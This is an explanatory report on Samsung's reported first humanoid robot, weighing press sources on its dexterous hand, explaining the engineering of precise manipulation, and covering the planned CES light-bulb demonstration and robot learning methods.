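# Samsung's First Humanoid Robot and Its Focus on Precise Industrial Manipulation

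## What is known of the robot, and what precise manipulation means

Samsung Electronics is developing a humanoid robot, a machine with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, shaped to work in places built for people. Samsung has not described the robot, but press reports say it will debut at CES, the electronics fair that runs in Las Vegas from 6 to 9 January 2027. The reports agree that Samsung has put most of its effort into the hands, so that the robot can handle small parts in a factory, and less into acrobatics.

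### The RX unit

The robot is Samsung's first only in the sense that its own engineers are developing it. Samsung was already the largest shareholder in the robot maker Rainbow Robotics, which the researchers behind Hubo, Korea's first bipedal walking robot, founded in 2011. At the end of 2024, Samsung paid about 267.4 billion won to raise its stake in Rainbow from 14.71% to 35%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Accelerates Core Technology for Humanoid Robots... LG Targets Commercial Market*. The in-house project runs separately from Rainbow, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Developing In-House Humanoid Robots; Forms CEO-Led RX Robotics Division* (2026), which relays a ZDNet story from August. ZDNet's sources also thought the robot was better than those of Samsung's main Korean rivals, but no published test supports this claim.

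On 21 July 2026 Samsung announced the Robotics eXperience (RX) Business Promotion Office, a new unit to develop and commercialise robots. According to Financial News' *The Next Frontier Is Robots* (2026), co-chief executive TM Roh heads the unit, and Lee Dong-geon, who used to lead robotics strategy at Hyundai Motor Group, runs its strategy team. Financial News also expected Kim Eui-gyeom of Ajou University, a specialist in robot hands, to join. Matei (2026) reports in *Samsung may unveil its HE and HR next-gen robots at CES 2027* that Lee leads the whole unit under Roh's supervision, but Financial News is the safer source because it was reporting Samsung's announcement directly.

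Until July, Samsung's robot work was divided among a Future Robotics group, the research arm Samsung Research, a department of the production technology institute, and Rainbow, according to *분산된 로봇 역량 결집…삼성전자, 로봇 기반 AI 자율공장 전환 가속* (이, 2026), an analysis for the technology newspaper ETNews. That arrangement could serve many kinds of robot but made it hard to move fast. 이 also predicted that RX would concentrate on precise and versatile manipulation, since Samsung was putting factories before homes, and the later reports support this prediction.

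RX held its first demonstration for executives within weeks. The robot took photographs by operating a camera with its hands, according to MoneyToday's *'Snap, Click' Samsung Robot Unveiled..No Tae-moon Inspects It Personally* (2026). Later in August, Shin (2026) reported in *Samsung Launches Dedicated ‘Physical AI’ Team… Internalizing Humanoid Control and Manipulation* that a new laboratory inside RX was working on the software for walking and handling objects.

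### The board demonstration and the reports that followed

On Thursday 26 November, RX showed a prototype to Samsung's board at the company's research campus in Umyeon-dong, Seoul. Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*, gives the fullest account. The board's chairman, Shin Je-yoon, attended the session of about 90 minutes with four other directors, as well as Roh and the chief technology officer. Cho Hye-kyung, one of the directors and a former president of the Korea Robotics Society, reportedly asked at each stage what technical advantage was Samsung's own.

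Kim's story appeared on the morning of Sunday 29 November. A Reuters story was online about two hours later and is available in full as AsiaOne's *Samsung Electronics gears up for debut of its first humanoid robot* (2026). It adds that the demonstration concentrated on whole-body control and on picking up and manipulating objects. By mid-afternoon, the business daily Edaily (이데일리) had published *부품 집고 돌리는 ‘로봇 손’…삼성 휴머노이드 베일 벗는다(종합)* (2026), which emphasizes a hand that can turn a part, or change its grip on it, after picking it up.

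The next day, 이 (2026) named two models, HR for industry and HE for research and entertainment, in the Newsway article *삼성·현대차·LG 휴머노이드 삼국지···공장 투입이 승부처*, which puts the first workplace trials in 2027. On 8 December, the iNews24 article *전구 갈아 끼우는 삼성 첫 휴머노이드⋯CES서 '손기술' 승부수* (황, 2026) gave HR's height and weight and reported that it has 20 motors in each hand and touch sensors in the fingertips. The article also mentions some tasks the robot may perform at CES, including changing a light bulb.

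### Who stands behind which fact

Very little of this comes from Samsung. In January The Korea Times (2026) quoted Roh as saying that robots for manufacturing would come first, followed gradually by robots for business customers and consumers. In March Samsung (2026) announced that all its manufacturing would move to "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, and it said that month that humanoids would be part of them. Kris Hauser, who heads the robotics lab at RX, talked to Reuters in September about how reliable a factory robot has to be. None of these on-record statements describes the prototype.

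Reuters learned of the prototype's board demonstration, the CES plan and the emphasis on hands from one person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because Samsung had not yet shown the machine in public. Samsung declined to comment. The story contains no dimensions, motor counts or success rates. It is reasonable to believe in the plan on this basis, though plans for a trade fair can change.

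The specifications are less well sourced. Kim cites "industry sources". 황 states HR's height and weight without a source, and reports the motors and touch sensors using the Korean phrases for "it is known that" and "word has it that". Such phrases could refer to a company briefing or a supplier's gossip, and readers can't tell which. 황 also describes a US patent application for a robot hand, which the patent office published in October. The application is Samsung's own document, but the robot's actual hand may differ from the one it describes.

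Agreement among the outlets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their three stories about one closed meeting appeared within a little over four hours on a Sunday and may well go back to the same few people. TechSpot's *Samsung to showcase its first humanoid robot at CES in January* (2026) retells the Reuters story under the label "Rumor mill" and adds no new source.

Some of the errors are mechanical. MoneyToday's English pages are machine translations, and in August one of them apparently turned *jinandal*, the Korean for "last month", into a chief executive named "Ji Nan-dal". The paper's August story also gives Goldman Sachs's forecast for the 2035 humanoid market as $38 billion, but its November story gives $138 billion. Numbers from these pages need a second source. The pictures in Newsway and iNews24 don't help readers, who have never seen the robot, because both outlets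 used AI-generated images.

### Two bodies, HR and HE

HR (Human Reference) is the model for manufacturing and logistics. At 176 cm and 75 kg, it has roughly the build of a grown man, which suits workstations designed for people. Korean press reports citing industry sources also list 30 degrees of freedom, a 5 kg payload and an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer. HE (Humanoid Extreme) is 138 cm tall, weighs 45 kg and has no hands. It is meant for research on whole-body movement and, according to Newsway, entertainment. If the reports are correct, Samsung is developing manipulation and athletic movement on separate robots. Samsung has confirmed none of these figures, and it remains unclear whether both models will appear at CES.

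A *degree of freedom* is one independent way a joint or mechanism can move. A door on its hinges has one. An object floating in space has six, three for its position and three for how it is turned, so an arm needs at least six to bring a hand to any position at any angle. The human arm has a seventh, so a person can hold a doorknob and still swing the elbow up and down.

Totals can mislead unless the reader knows which parts they cover. Rainbow Robotics counts 24 for its RB-Y1, a two-armed robot on wheels: two in the wheels, six in the torso, seven in each arm and two in the head. The count excludes hands. Nvidia's reference humanoid for researchers has 31 in the body and 22 in each hand, according to IT-Online, for a total of 75. HR's 30 almost certainly covers only the body, because 황 reports 40 motors for the two hands alone.

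An *actuator* is the motor, gearing and electronics that move a joint. LG describes its actuators as motors, drives and reducers in one compact module. The reducer is a set of gears that reduces speed to increase force, like low gear on a bicycle.

*Payload* is the weight a robot can hold and move. The RB-Y1 can carry 3 kg per arm, and Nvidia's reference robot has a rated arm payload of 7 kg and a peak of 15 kg. If HR's 5 kg is also per arm, it falls between the two rated figures. A 5 kg payload is enough for a laptop or a tray of twenty phones, but far too little for a heavy crate. HR's computer is not very distinctive, since NVIDIA (2026) uses the same Jetson Thor line in its reference robot for onboard reasoning and control.

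### A box and a pin

*Precise manipulation* means grasping, turning, regrasping and placing small objects with controlled position and force. Carrying a box requires almost none of this. A robot presses its palms against the sides, and it hardly matters if they land a centimetre off or press 50% harder than necessary. It keeps the same grip from shelf to pallet. The difficulty lies in weight and balance, so whether a robot can do the job depends on its payload and legs.

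Suppose a steel pin, 3 mm thick and 20 mm long, lies flat on a bench and has to be placed upright in a hole 3.2 mm wide.

First the robot has to pick up the pin. Its fingertips hide the pin from the cameras as they close, and a clumsy touch sends it rolling. From here on the robot depends on *tactile sensors*, which measure contact and pressure in the skin or fingertip. People likewise use touch to find a key in a coat pocket.

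The pin is lying flat and has to be turned upright. A robot could do this by turning its whole wrist, if its forearm has room to swing. Otherwise, its fingers must turn the pin while holding it, as a person rolls a pen into writing position. Moving or turning an object within the grasp, without putting it down, is called *in-hand manipulation*. The robot risks dropping the object because some fingers have to slide or let go while the others keep hold.

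If the fingers now cover the end of the pin that goes into the hole, the hand has to regrasp the pin higher up. A simple gripper would have to set the pin down and start again. Edaily and Kim both identify turning and regrasping as the purpose of Samsung's hand.

The robot must then insert the pin within the *tolerance*, the largest error in position or size at which a part still fits. The hole is 0.2 mm wider than the pin, so the pin's centre can be up to 0.1 mm from the hole's centre. A good arm can meet that. Rainbow states that the RB-Y1's arm has a repeatability better than ±0.05 mm, meaning it returns to the same point within that distance. But if the pin is tilted by one degree in the fingers, its tip is out of place by 20 mm × sin 1°, or about 0.35 mm. That is more than three times the tolerance, and a more precise arm would not correct this error, which comes from the grip.

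The solution is *force control*, which adjusts a movement according to the measured contact force as well as the position. Under position control alone, the hand would keep pushing the pin against the rim until something bent. With force control, it eases off when it meets resistance and moves the tip around until the pin drops in, as a person does when plugging in a lamp behind a sofa by feel. MoneyToday drew the same contrast in August, writing that walking, jumping and dancing need sophisticated control of the body, but hands must also detect contact instantly and correct their force in real time.

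A factory robot must also meet a cycle time and a success rate. *Cycle time* is the time a workstation has for one complete operation. If the robot takes longer, work backs up. *Success rate* is the share of attempted operations that the robot completes correctly without human help. Improving one can worsen the other, because a second try at the hole can save the operation but takes more time.

Hauser told Reuters in September that a factory owner would laugh at a 99% success rate and wants 99.99% before putting a robot on the line. He called this "a very punishing kind of game." With a cycle time of ten seconds, a robot performs 2,880 operations in an eight-hour shift. It fails about 29 times a shift at 99%, and about once in three and a half shifts at 99.99%. The pin is harder because it needs four steps in a row. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the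 whole operation succeeds only about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). For the whole operation to reach 99.99%, each step can fail no more than about once in 40,000 tries.

No stage demonstration can establish a 99.99% success rate. Ninety minutes of ten-second operations without a pause would allow 540 trials. If every one succeeded, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.56%, or that the success rate is above roughly 99.4%. Evidence for 99.99% would take some 30,000 successes in a row, or about 83 hours of operation. The session on 26 November also had to fit in whole-body control and a director's questions, so it cannot have come close to that number.

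## Samsung's robot hand

TM Roh told the shareholders' meeting in March 2026 that Samsung would build up its strength in areas such as "robot AI hand technology", according to Financial News. Details of the hand come from press reports, one supplier and a patent application.

Samsung already had a team working on hands by then. That month, Fan and Li's *Samsung gives humanoid robots a hand with new dexterity-focused Hand Lab* reported on a new unit for hands with many degrees of freedom. Hand Lab was part of the old Future Robotics group, according to MoneyToday, and by August it belonged to RX, according to Edaily. Nam (2026) writes in *Korean tech giants take different paths in humanoid robot race* that Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, visited RX in October and reportedly reviewed its progress on hands.

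### Twenty motors and a sense of touch

According to press reports, each hand has five fingers, 20 motors and touch sensors in the fingertips. The Korea Daily's *Humanoid Robot Hands* (2026) gives the motor count and credits the JoongAng Ilbo, a Seoul newspaper, for its account of the robot. 황 gave the same number about a day later, so the two articles may be based on the same report.

Twenty motors would be enough to copy most of what a human hand does. Each finger has four movements, because it swings forward and back and from side to side at the knuckle, and bends at two joints further along. The thumb has roughly as many, so one motor per movement comes to 20. Many designers save a motor per finger by linking the last two joints. This loses little, because people can hardly bend the last joint of a finger without bending the one before it.

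The number of motors can differ from the number of degrees of freedom. Some hands use two motors per joint, one to bend it and one to straighten it, as muscles do. If Samsung's hand works this way, its 20 motors would give only 10 degrees of freedom. Even then, HR's reported 30 degrees of freedom could not include both hands, because the hands would use 20 and leave only 10, too few for two arms, let alone the legs.

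Samsung has at least two possible suppliers for the touch sensors. The ZDNet Korea column *삼성은 왜 중국 로봇의 '손끝'에 돈을 걸었나* (유, 2026) explains that Samsung has invested in PaXini, a Chinese maker of touch sensors for humanoids that is preparing a stock market listing in China. The other is Midas H&T, whose chief executive, Jang Se-yun, spoke on 10 November about developing an electronic skin with Samsung for its in-house humanoid. *마이다스H&T, 삼성 휴머노이드 손에 '전자피부' 입힌다* (진, 2026) reports that the skin is for the hand. It is supposedly a fortieth as thick as other products and costs a third as much or less. Because Jang was speaking at a start-up event on Samsung's research campus, his remarks are the nearest thing to an official statement about any component of the hand, but they don't establish that the CES prototype will use the skin.

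It is unclear whether HR will have one hand or a choice of two for different levels of precision. A choice would make commercial sense, since a robot that sorts trays doesn't need fingers precise enough to plug in a connector. The robotics company Tesollo has a five-finger hand with 20 degrees of freedom and an optional version with 15, according to Assembly Magazine. Samsung's research institute in Japan is also working on a separate hand for gripping greasy plates, which Edaily reported in October as groundwork for a household robot.

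### What a finger joint can take from a folding phone

Kim Ahyoung of MoneyToday wrote that the hands use machining and assembly techniques that Samsung developed while mass-producing hinges for Galaxy folding phones. 강 (2026), in Newsway's *삼성 휴머노이드 CES서 베일 벗는다*, makes the same claim. Both reporters are describing ways of making and assembling small parts. Other outlets broadened the claim when they repeated it. The Korea Daily wrote that Samsung had adapted its "hinge technology" for the robot's joints, and Mehta (2026), in *Samsung’s first humanoid robot could get a (literal) hand*, described it as a mechanism from the foldables. No evidence suggests that HR has phone hinges in its fingers.

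A folding phone's hinge packs gears, cams and springs into a space a few millimetres deep. The parts have to fit tightly, because any looseness lets the phone's two halves drift out of line and strains the screen. They also have to survive years of folding. Samsung advertised its early folding phones as good for 200,000 folds, or about five years at 100 folds a day. The company also has to make millions of hinges that work alike.

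Much of this applies to a robot finger. Its joints are also made of tiny metal parts, and a loose shaft lets the fingertip move out of position. As in the phone, wires have to cross the joint and bend with it without breaking. Experience with mass production may be the most useful. Precise robot hands mostly use ball-bearing joints, which are expensive, hard to assemble and easily damaged by shocks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Development of Core Technology for Robot Hands*. A company that assembles small metal joints by the million could plausibly make them for less.

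But a phone hinge has no motor and carries almost no load. It is also designed to have friction, which holds a half-open phone at the angle the owner chose. In a robot finger, friction makes the fingertip's force harder to estimate.

A robot also bends its fingers far more often than anyone folds a phone. If a finger joint bent once per operation, with one operation every ten seconds, it would pass 200,000 bends in about 69 eight-hour shifts, or 23 days of round-the-clock work. Samsung claims more folds for its later phones, but even a hinge good for 500,000 would last only about 58 days of continuous work. The methods used to manufacture phone hinges are therefore useful for making finger joints, but the hinges are a poor guide to how long those joints must last.

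### The patent application

Samsung's October application is titled "Finger, hand and robot device including the same" (translated from 황's Korean). The 40-page document describes a five-fingered hand modeled on a human one, with rigid frames as bones, shafts as joints and cables as tendons.

Each finger from the index to the little finger has several frames and *pulleys*, the grooved wheels that guide a cable. An actuator turns to shorten the cable, which pulls a frame around its shaft and bends the finger. Turning the actuator the other way lets the finger straighten. Nam adds that the actuators sit in the palm and that the design uses both active and passive pulleys. These terms usually mean that a motor drives the active pulleys and a cable turns the passive ones. Connecting the pulleys of neighbouring joints coordinates their movement, so one motor could curl a finger around a cup without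 a separate command for each joint.

The joints also yield when something knocks the finger, and a restoring force then returns it to its earlier posture. A spring would be the obvious way to do this, though 황 doesn't name the part. This suits a factory, because a stiff finger that hits a metal housing sends the shock straight into its gears. Some softness also helps with insertion, since a part that touches the rim of a hole can shift sideways instead of jamming. But the fingertip's position is harder to calculate when something presses on it. Honda handles collisions with software instead. Its multi-fingered hand can detect an impact at 1.23 metres per second and switch to a control mode that absorbs the force.

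The thumb has its own rotating structure, so it can swing across to face the other fingers and press against them. The drawings include one of a hand wrapping all its fingers around a round object and one of fingertips picking up a small object. Electronics assembly mostly needs the fingertip grasp. Neither drawing shows that the hand can turn a part while holding it, the skill press reports emphasize. That skill depends at least as much on sensors and control software as on the fingers.

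Samsung has long filed patents on robot hands, though companies often file for designs they never build. *Robot hand and robot having the same* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2013) describes a hand in which some finger joints can move without affecting the others. Samsung owns the patent, which was filed in January 2011, more than 15 years before the RX prototype.

### Cables, or a motor at each joint?

Three days after the board demonstration, Kim Ahyoung reported that "actuators are directly connected to each finger joint". Taken literally, this describes *direct joint drive*, in which motors move the joints without long cables. The application instead describes *tendon drive*, in which motors pull cables that bend and straighten the fingers. Kim's newspaper, MoneyToday, had reported in August that Samsung was developing a tendon drive. Nam wrote the same about RX ten days before Kim's story.

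The disagreement may be a matter of wording. Kim's article is a machine translation, and the original could have meant that each joint has its own motor, which might still move the joint by pulling a short cable. A reporter could reasonably call that "direct" compared with a hand whose motors sit in the forearm and pull long cables.

Samsung may also have changed the design, and the prototype could be a later hand. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing, so this one probably dates from April 2025 or earlier, at least 15 months before RX existed. A design change would not explain why Nam still reported cables in November, but Nam relied partly on the application and may have been describing old plans.

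Alternatively, the hand may use both methods. Motors in the palm could turn the knuckles directly while cables move the joints further out. The limited space in the palm is a reason to take this design seriously. A palm of 90 by 85 by 30 mm has a volume of about 230 cubic centimetres. Twenty geared motors, each 12 mm thick and 45 mm long, would fill about 100 cubic centimetres, and the pulleys, electronics and frame would also need room. It would be easier to put some of the motors in the fingers or the forearm.

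Cables of some kind seem slightly more likely than a motor at every joint. MoneyToday's August report also suggests cables, and it can't have been based on the application, which came out two months later. Neither the application nor the press can show what is inside the prototype. Visitors to CES may be able to tell from the thickness of the fingers, since cables would allow them to be slim and motors would not.

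### Three ways to move a finger

A third option is *linkage drive*, in which rigid bars connected by pins carry movement from the motor to the joint. The choice matters because each drive has its own weaknesses. The table below compares the three in general terms, though a good design can overcome some of the drawbacks. *Backlash* is the movement a mechanism loses to gaps between its parts when it changes direction.

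| | Direct joint drive | Tendon drive | Linkage drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Limited by the size of motor that fits at the joint | High, because large motors can sit further back | High, because motors can sit in the palm |
| Weight | Heavy fingers | Light fingers, with the weight in the palm or forearm | In between, since the bars add some weight |
| Friction | In the gears | Along the cable, and it changes as the fingers bend | At every pin |
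| Backlash | In the gears | Little while the cables stay tight, but they stretch | Small gaps that add up from pin to pin |
| Durability | Heat and shocks threaten motors and gears | Cables wear and stretch | No cables to wear, but pins loosen and bars can bend |
| Repair | Simple if each finger is a separate unit | New cables, then careful tightening | Often means taking the finger apart |

Force is a problem for all of them because a finger is a poor lever. Pressing with 34 newtons (N), about the weight of 3.5 kg, at the tip of a straight 80 mm finger takes 34 × 0.08, or about 2.7 newton-metres, of torque at the knuckle. A motor small enough to fit inside a finger produces only a few thousandths of a newton-metre, so it needs gears that multiply the torque several hundred times and also fit inside the finger.

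Direct joint drive allows precise control, but Nam names motor weight and heat as its main difficulties. He cites Boston Dynamics as a company that uses it. Hands of this type can be easy to repair. The maker's announcement *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2* describes a hand with 20 degrees of freedom and no tendons or linkages, whose fingers come off with a few screws. It also gives a nominal payload of 15 kg.

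Engineers sometimes use "direct drive" more strictly, for a motor without gears. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, so without gear friction, engineers can tell from the current how hard the finger is pressing. Sogang University's *Research Projects* includes work that uses torque measurements from a gripper with this type of motor to transfer grasping skills from simulation to a real machine.

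A tendon drive allows a bigger motor, but the cable has to withstand a large pull. If the cable runs over a pulley with a radius of 8 mm at the knuckle, a fingertip force of 34 N requires a tension of 34 × 80 / 8, or 340 N, about the weight of a 35 kg load. If the load stretches the cable by 0.1 mm, the joint turns by about 0.7 degrees.

Friction is harder to deal with. When a cable slides around a bend, the tension falls by a factor of e^(−μθ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the total angle of the bend in radians. If μ is 0.1 and the bends add up to 180 degrees, only 73 N of a 100 N pull from the motor reaches the finger. If the finger is yielding to an outside push, friction works in the other direction, and the same pull can result in a tension of up to 137 N at the finger. The motor's pull is therefore a poor measure of the force at the fingertip. Pulleys that turn freely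 avoid most of this loss, which is presumably one reason Samsung's application includes so many.

Recent research has made progress on these problems. Lee, Suthar and Jeong (2026), in *Twisted String Actuation Module for Compact Robotic Finger*, built an actuator that shortens a string by twisting it. They reduced its *hysteresis*, the difference in position between bending and straightening under the same command, and could bend the finger accurately in both directions. Min, Kim and Shim (2025), in *Antagonistic Bowden-Cable Actuation of a Lightweight Robotic Hand*, point out that hands with strong, fast fingers usually need heavy actuators, which leave the arm able to carry less. Their lightweight hand uses Bowden cables, which slide inside a sheath like a bicycle's brake cable.

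The Mimic Hand M1, from the Swiss start-up Mimic Robotics, illustrates that trade-off. It is a tendon-driven industrial hand with its motors in the forearm, and ETNews reported in July that it can hold more than 25 kg. But it weighs about 1.8 kg, which would be more than a third of HR's reported 5 kg payload if that payload had to include the hand.

### Kim Ui-gyeom's linkage hand

Kim Ui-gyeom, the Ajou University professor who was joining RX according to Korean newspaper reports in the summer, became known for a linkage drive. He and his colleagues published their hand in *Nature Communications* in 2021 and called it ILDA, for "integrated linkage-driven dexterous anthropomorphic". English sources spell his name in several ways. The Asia Business Daily's *Cutting Paper with Scissors and Catching Raw Eggs* quotes Ui-gyeom Kim explaining how the hand works. The related patent application,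 *Finger Mechanism and Robot Hand Comprising Same* (Choi, Do and colleagues, 2022), lists Uikyum Kim among the inventors and describes the same three movements in each finger.

The finger moves forward and back and from side to side at the knuckle, and forward and back at the middle joint. In the patent application, the motors sit to one side of the finger mechanism rather than at the individual knuckles, and rigid bars transmit their movement. Kim told the newspaper that the hard part was fitting three independent movements into a space the size of a finger.

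Scimex's *This robot hand is so dextrous it can use tweezers* reports that the ILDA hand has 20 joints and 15 degrees of freedom. Five of the joints must therefore follow the movement of others. The hand weighs less than 1.1 kg and can press with 34 N at a fingertip. It has touch sensors, and its developers showed it holding an egg and using scissors and tweezers. All its components fit inside the hand, so a user can attach it to an existing robot arm without rebuilding the forearm.

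ILDA is the best published evidence of what Kim, RX's new expert, can build, but it is weak evidence about the November prototype. Newspapers still described his move as upcoming in August, and three months would be very little time to design a hand from scratch. His influence is more likely to appear in a later version. He could also influence the hand's control and sensing, even if it uses no linkage bars.

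### Half a degree at the fingertip

A drive alone cannot make a finger precise enough for electronics assembly. If the knuckle of an 80 mm finger is half a degree off its intended angle, the fingertip is out of place by 80 mm × sin 0.5°, or 0.7 mm.

Inside a phone, small flat connectors join parts such as the screen and battery to the main board. Some connectors in Molex's SlimStack range have contacts only 0.35 mm apart. The tolerance differs slightly from this spacing because sloping edges guide the plug into its socket, but they usually correct an error of only a few tenths of a millimetre. Half a degree is therefore too much, since it produces an error of 0.7 mm, twice the spacing of the contacts.

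If the middle joint is 45 mm from the tip and the last joint 25 mm, an error of half a degree at each adds a further 0.4 and 0.2 mm or so. In the worst case, all three errors are in the same direction and total 1.3 mm. To keep the tip within 0.1 mm, the knuckle would have to be accurate to about 0.07 degrees even if the other joints were perfect.

Calibration can remove part of the error. If a joint is always half a degree off in the same direction, the software can subtract half a degree. A fixed correction doesn't work for errors that change with load, direction of movement or wear. For example, a cable stretches more when the finger presses harder, and backlash appears only when a joint reverses. These errors differ from one drive to another, and calculating the joint's position from the motor's position tends to miss them.

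The robot therefore has to measure the error where it occurs. A camera can directly compare the positions of the plug and socket, so the joint angles matter less. If each pixel covers 0.05 mm, an image 2,000 pixels wide shows an area 100 mm across, enough for much of a phone. But the fingers and the plug hide the contacts in the last millimetre, and a camera can't measure pressure.

Force control has to take over there, as it did with the steel pin. Sensors in the fingertips can detect that the plug has tilted or that one edge has met the socket before the other. The force changes suddenly when the connector snaps into place, which signals the robot to stop pushing.

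How well this works depends on the sensors. The Mimic hand detects forces of about 50 grams, according to 이. That is enough to detect a plug pressing against the edge of a socket, but not the weight of the pin, which is about one gram. Honda's hand has a six-axis force sensor in each fingertip, which measures pushing and twisting in every direction, and 288 channels of touch sensing across the fingers and palm. Samsung has published no such figures, and "touch sensors in the fingertips" could describe anything from a simple pressure switch to a system like Honda's.

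### The missing specifications

Samsung has not disclosed the hand's weight, fingertip force or finger speed. It also hasn't published the repeatability of the fingertips, which matters more for small parts than the number of motors. The sensors' resolution, smallest detectable force and sampling rate are unknown too.

The hand's lifetime is another gap. Honda reports that its hand completed more than 450,000 cycles under various loads, including 24,000 in which it lifted a 5 kg weight, and doesn't say that the hand had worn out by the end. This is a serious test, but at one cycle every ten seconds, 450,000 cycles amount to 156 eight-hour shifts, or less than half a year at one shift a day. Samsung would need to show that its hand lasts at least as long, and how long it takes to replace a cable, a finger or a worn patch of skin.

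No price is available either. 황 cites a forecast from the research firm TrendForce of more than two million humanoids sold in 2030, and puts the market for dexterous hands that year at about $6 billion. That works out to at most $3,000 per robot, or $1,500 per hand. The estimate is rough because not every humanoid will have such hands and some companies will buy the hands separately. But a hand with 20 motors, their gears and a full set of touch sensors would have to be made cheaply to sell at that price, and Samsung's experience with phone hinges could help most in keeping the cost down.

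## The light bulb demonstration and how robots learn such tasks

At CES, outsiders should get their first chance to see what Samsung's hand can do. The Korea Daily, relaying the JoongAng Ilbo, reports that the robot will screw in a light bulb, perform a "finger dance", and sort objects and hand them over. It adds that Samsung will ship the robot to the United States in mid-December. 황 described nearly the same demonstrations, but only as hearsay. Samsung has not confirmed the demonstrations or the shipping plan.

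### What each demonstration would test

In the finger dance, the robot moves its five fingers one by one. This would show whether the fingers can move independently, how fast they are and whether they shake when they stop. Because the fingers don't touch anything, engineers could record the whole dance in advance and play it back with the cameras and touch sensors switched off. The dance therefore doesn't show whether the hand can hold a fragile object, such as an egg, without crushing it.

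Sorting tests vision, because the robot must recognise each object and choose how to hold it. Handing an object over also tests touch and timing. The robot must hold on until the person has a firm grip, which it can detect from the pull, and then let go. Neither task needs much precision, though. An object can land anywhere in a bin, and a simple two-jaw gripper can sort most things.

The bulb is the hardest of the three, but it requires less precision than The Korea Daily suggests in calling it "a direct test of industrial-grade precision". A standard household bulb has a coarse, rounded thread that advances about 3.6 mm per turn, and the end of its cap tapers, so it can enter the socket a few millimetres off-centre. The steel pin described earlier had to be within 0.1 mm. The task does test control of force, and regrasping if the fingers do the turning. Force control matters less with many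 LED bulbs, because their plastic covers are hard to break.

Neither newspaper says whether the robot will work on its own or by *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, often with sensor gloves. A teleoperated bulb change would still fairly test the hand's mechanics, but it would show nothing about what the robot has learned.

### How to screw in a bulb

First the robot has to grasp the bulb firmly enough to turn it. Suppose *n* fingers each press towards the middle of the bulb with a force *N*. Friction lets each finger push sideways along the glass with a force of up to μ*N*, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the fingers touch the glass at a distance *r* from the bulb's axis, each can produce a torque of up to μ*Nr*. Together they must at least match τ, the torque with which the socket resists:

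n × μ × N × r ≥ τ

If three fingers grip a bulb with a radius of 30 mm, the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the resisting torque is 0.2 newton-metres, each finger must press with at least 0.2 / (3 × 0.5 × 0.03), or about 4.4 N, roughly the weight of 450 grams. These values are illustrative, not measurements of Samsung's robot.

That is not much force compared with the 34 N that Kim Ui-gyeom's ILDA hand can press with at a fingertip. But the robot doesn't know the friction in advance. If the glass is greasy and the coefficient falls to 0.25, the required force doubles to 8.9 N. A robot without good touch sensors has to guess how hard to press, while one with them can start gently and press harder when it detects the glass beginning to slip.

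The robot must then align the bulb with the socket. If the fingers hold the bulb at its widest part, the end of the cap is about 80 mm away, and a three-degree tilt moves it sideways by about 4 mm (80 mm × sin 3°), which may be enough for the cap to hit the socket's rim. As with the phone connector, the hand may block the camera's view of the misalignment.

A bulb is most likely to jam at the first thread, since turning it while it is crooked can cross the threads. People sometimes turn a bulb backwards until it drops slightly, which shows that the threads are ready to engage, and then turn it forwards. A robot could do the same by monitoring the force on its hand and the hand's height.

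Suppose the bulb needs three full turns. If the fingers turn it 60 degrees at a time, the job takes 18 strokes with 17 regrasps between them. Even if each regrasp succeeds 99% of the time, all 17 succeed only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). The hand also has to move about 11 mm towards the socket as the bulb screws in.

A robot can screw in a bulb more easily by turning its wrist. Some robot wrists can turn much further than a human's, and one that spins freely doesn't need to regrasp the bulb. Visitors to CES can therefore look at which part of the robot turns. If the wrist does all the turning, the demonstration has little to do with in-hand manipulation.

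Finally, the robot has to stop turning when the bulb reaches the bottom of the socket and the resistance rises. A light grip provides some protection against overtightening because the fingers slip if the torque gets too high. In the example, fingers pressing with 4.4 N slip once the torque exceeds 0.2 newton-metres, but fingers pressing with 10 N can apply up to 0.45. If the power is on, the bulb also lights up when it is in place, which is a more convenient signal than most factory parts give.

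### Learning from human movement

According to Kim, who cites industry sources, Samsung's robot learns by imitating human movements and by practising repeatedly in virtual environments. IT之家's *三星自研人形机器人将于CES 2027首秀，主打“进厂打工”能力* (2026), which relays a story in Korea's Electronic Times, describes the same two methods. Both articles say these methods make the robot's motion natural, but neither connects them to a particular hand skill, so Samsung may be using them mainly for whole-body movement.

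In *imitation learning*, a robot learns from recordings of people doing the task. Some are videos or motion-capture recordings of human hands. Others come from teleoperation and contain the robot's camera images, joint positions and sometimes touch signals, along with the movements the operator commanded.

The robot learns a *policy* from these recordings, a function that takes what the robot senses at each moment and returns its next movement. In the simplest version, training adjusts the policy π to minimize the average of ‖π(o) − a‖², where *o* is what the robot sensed and *a* is what the demonstrator did. The robot then moves roughly as the demonstrator would have in the same situation.

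Contact is hard to copy from video, which shows where the fingers are but only indirectly how hard they press. A person holding a glass bulb with 4 N of force looks almost the same as one holding it with 10 N.

Human hands also differ from robot hands in size and shape. If a robot with longer fingers copies a person's joint angles, its fingertips end up in the wrong place and may miss the bulb or squeeze it too hard. NVIDIA lists translating demonstrations between different bodies among the main obstacles in robot learning. Teleoperation avoids this problem because the robot's own hand makes the recorded movements. But the operator usually feels little of what the robot touches and so tends to handle objects clumsily during demonstrations.

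Skilled demonstrators cause a different problem. If they line up every bulb correctly, the recordings contain no examples of straightening a crooked one. A small error can then put the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

### Practice in simulation

Robots usually practise in simulation through *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by a score. Engineers supply digital models of the robot, bulb and socket, including their masses and friction, along with a rule for awarding points. The robot might gain points as the bulb sinks into the socket and lose them for dropping the bulb. The resulting policy is the one that collects the most points over many attempts.

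Simulated practice breaks no real bulbs and accumulates quickly. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed get 24,000 hours of practice in a day. They also make mistakes, which good human demonstrations leave out, and can learn to recover from them.

Engineers have used simulation for years to teach robots to walk. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, describes how researchers now use it to teach them to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Nvidia develops simulation software, so it has an interest in promoting it, but the shift toward precise assembly matches what Samsung would need.

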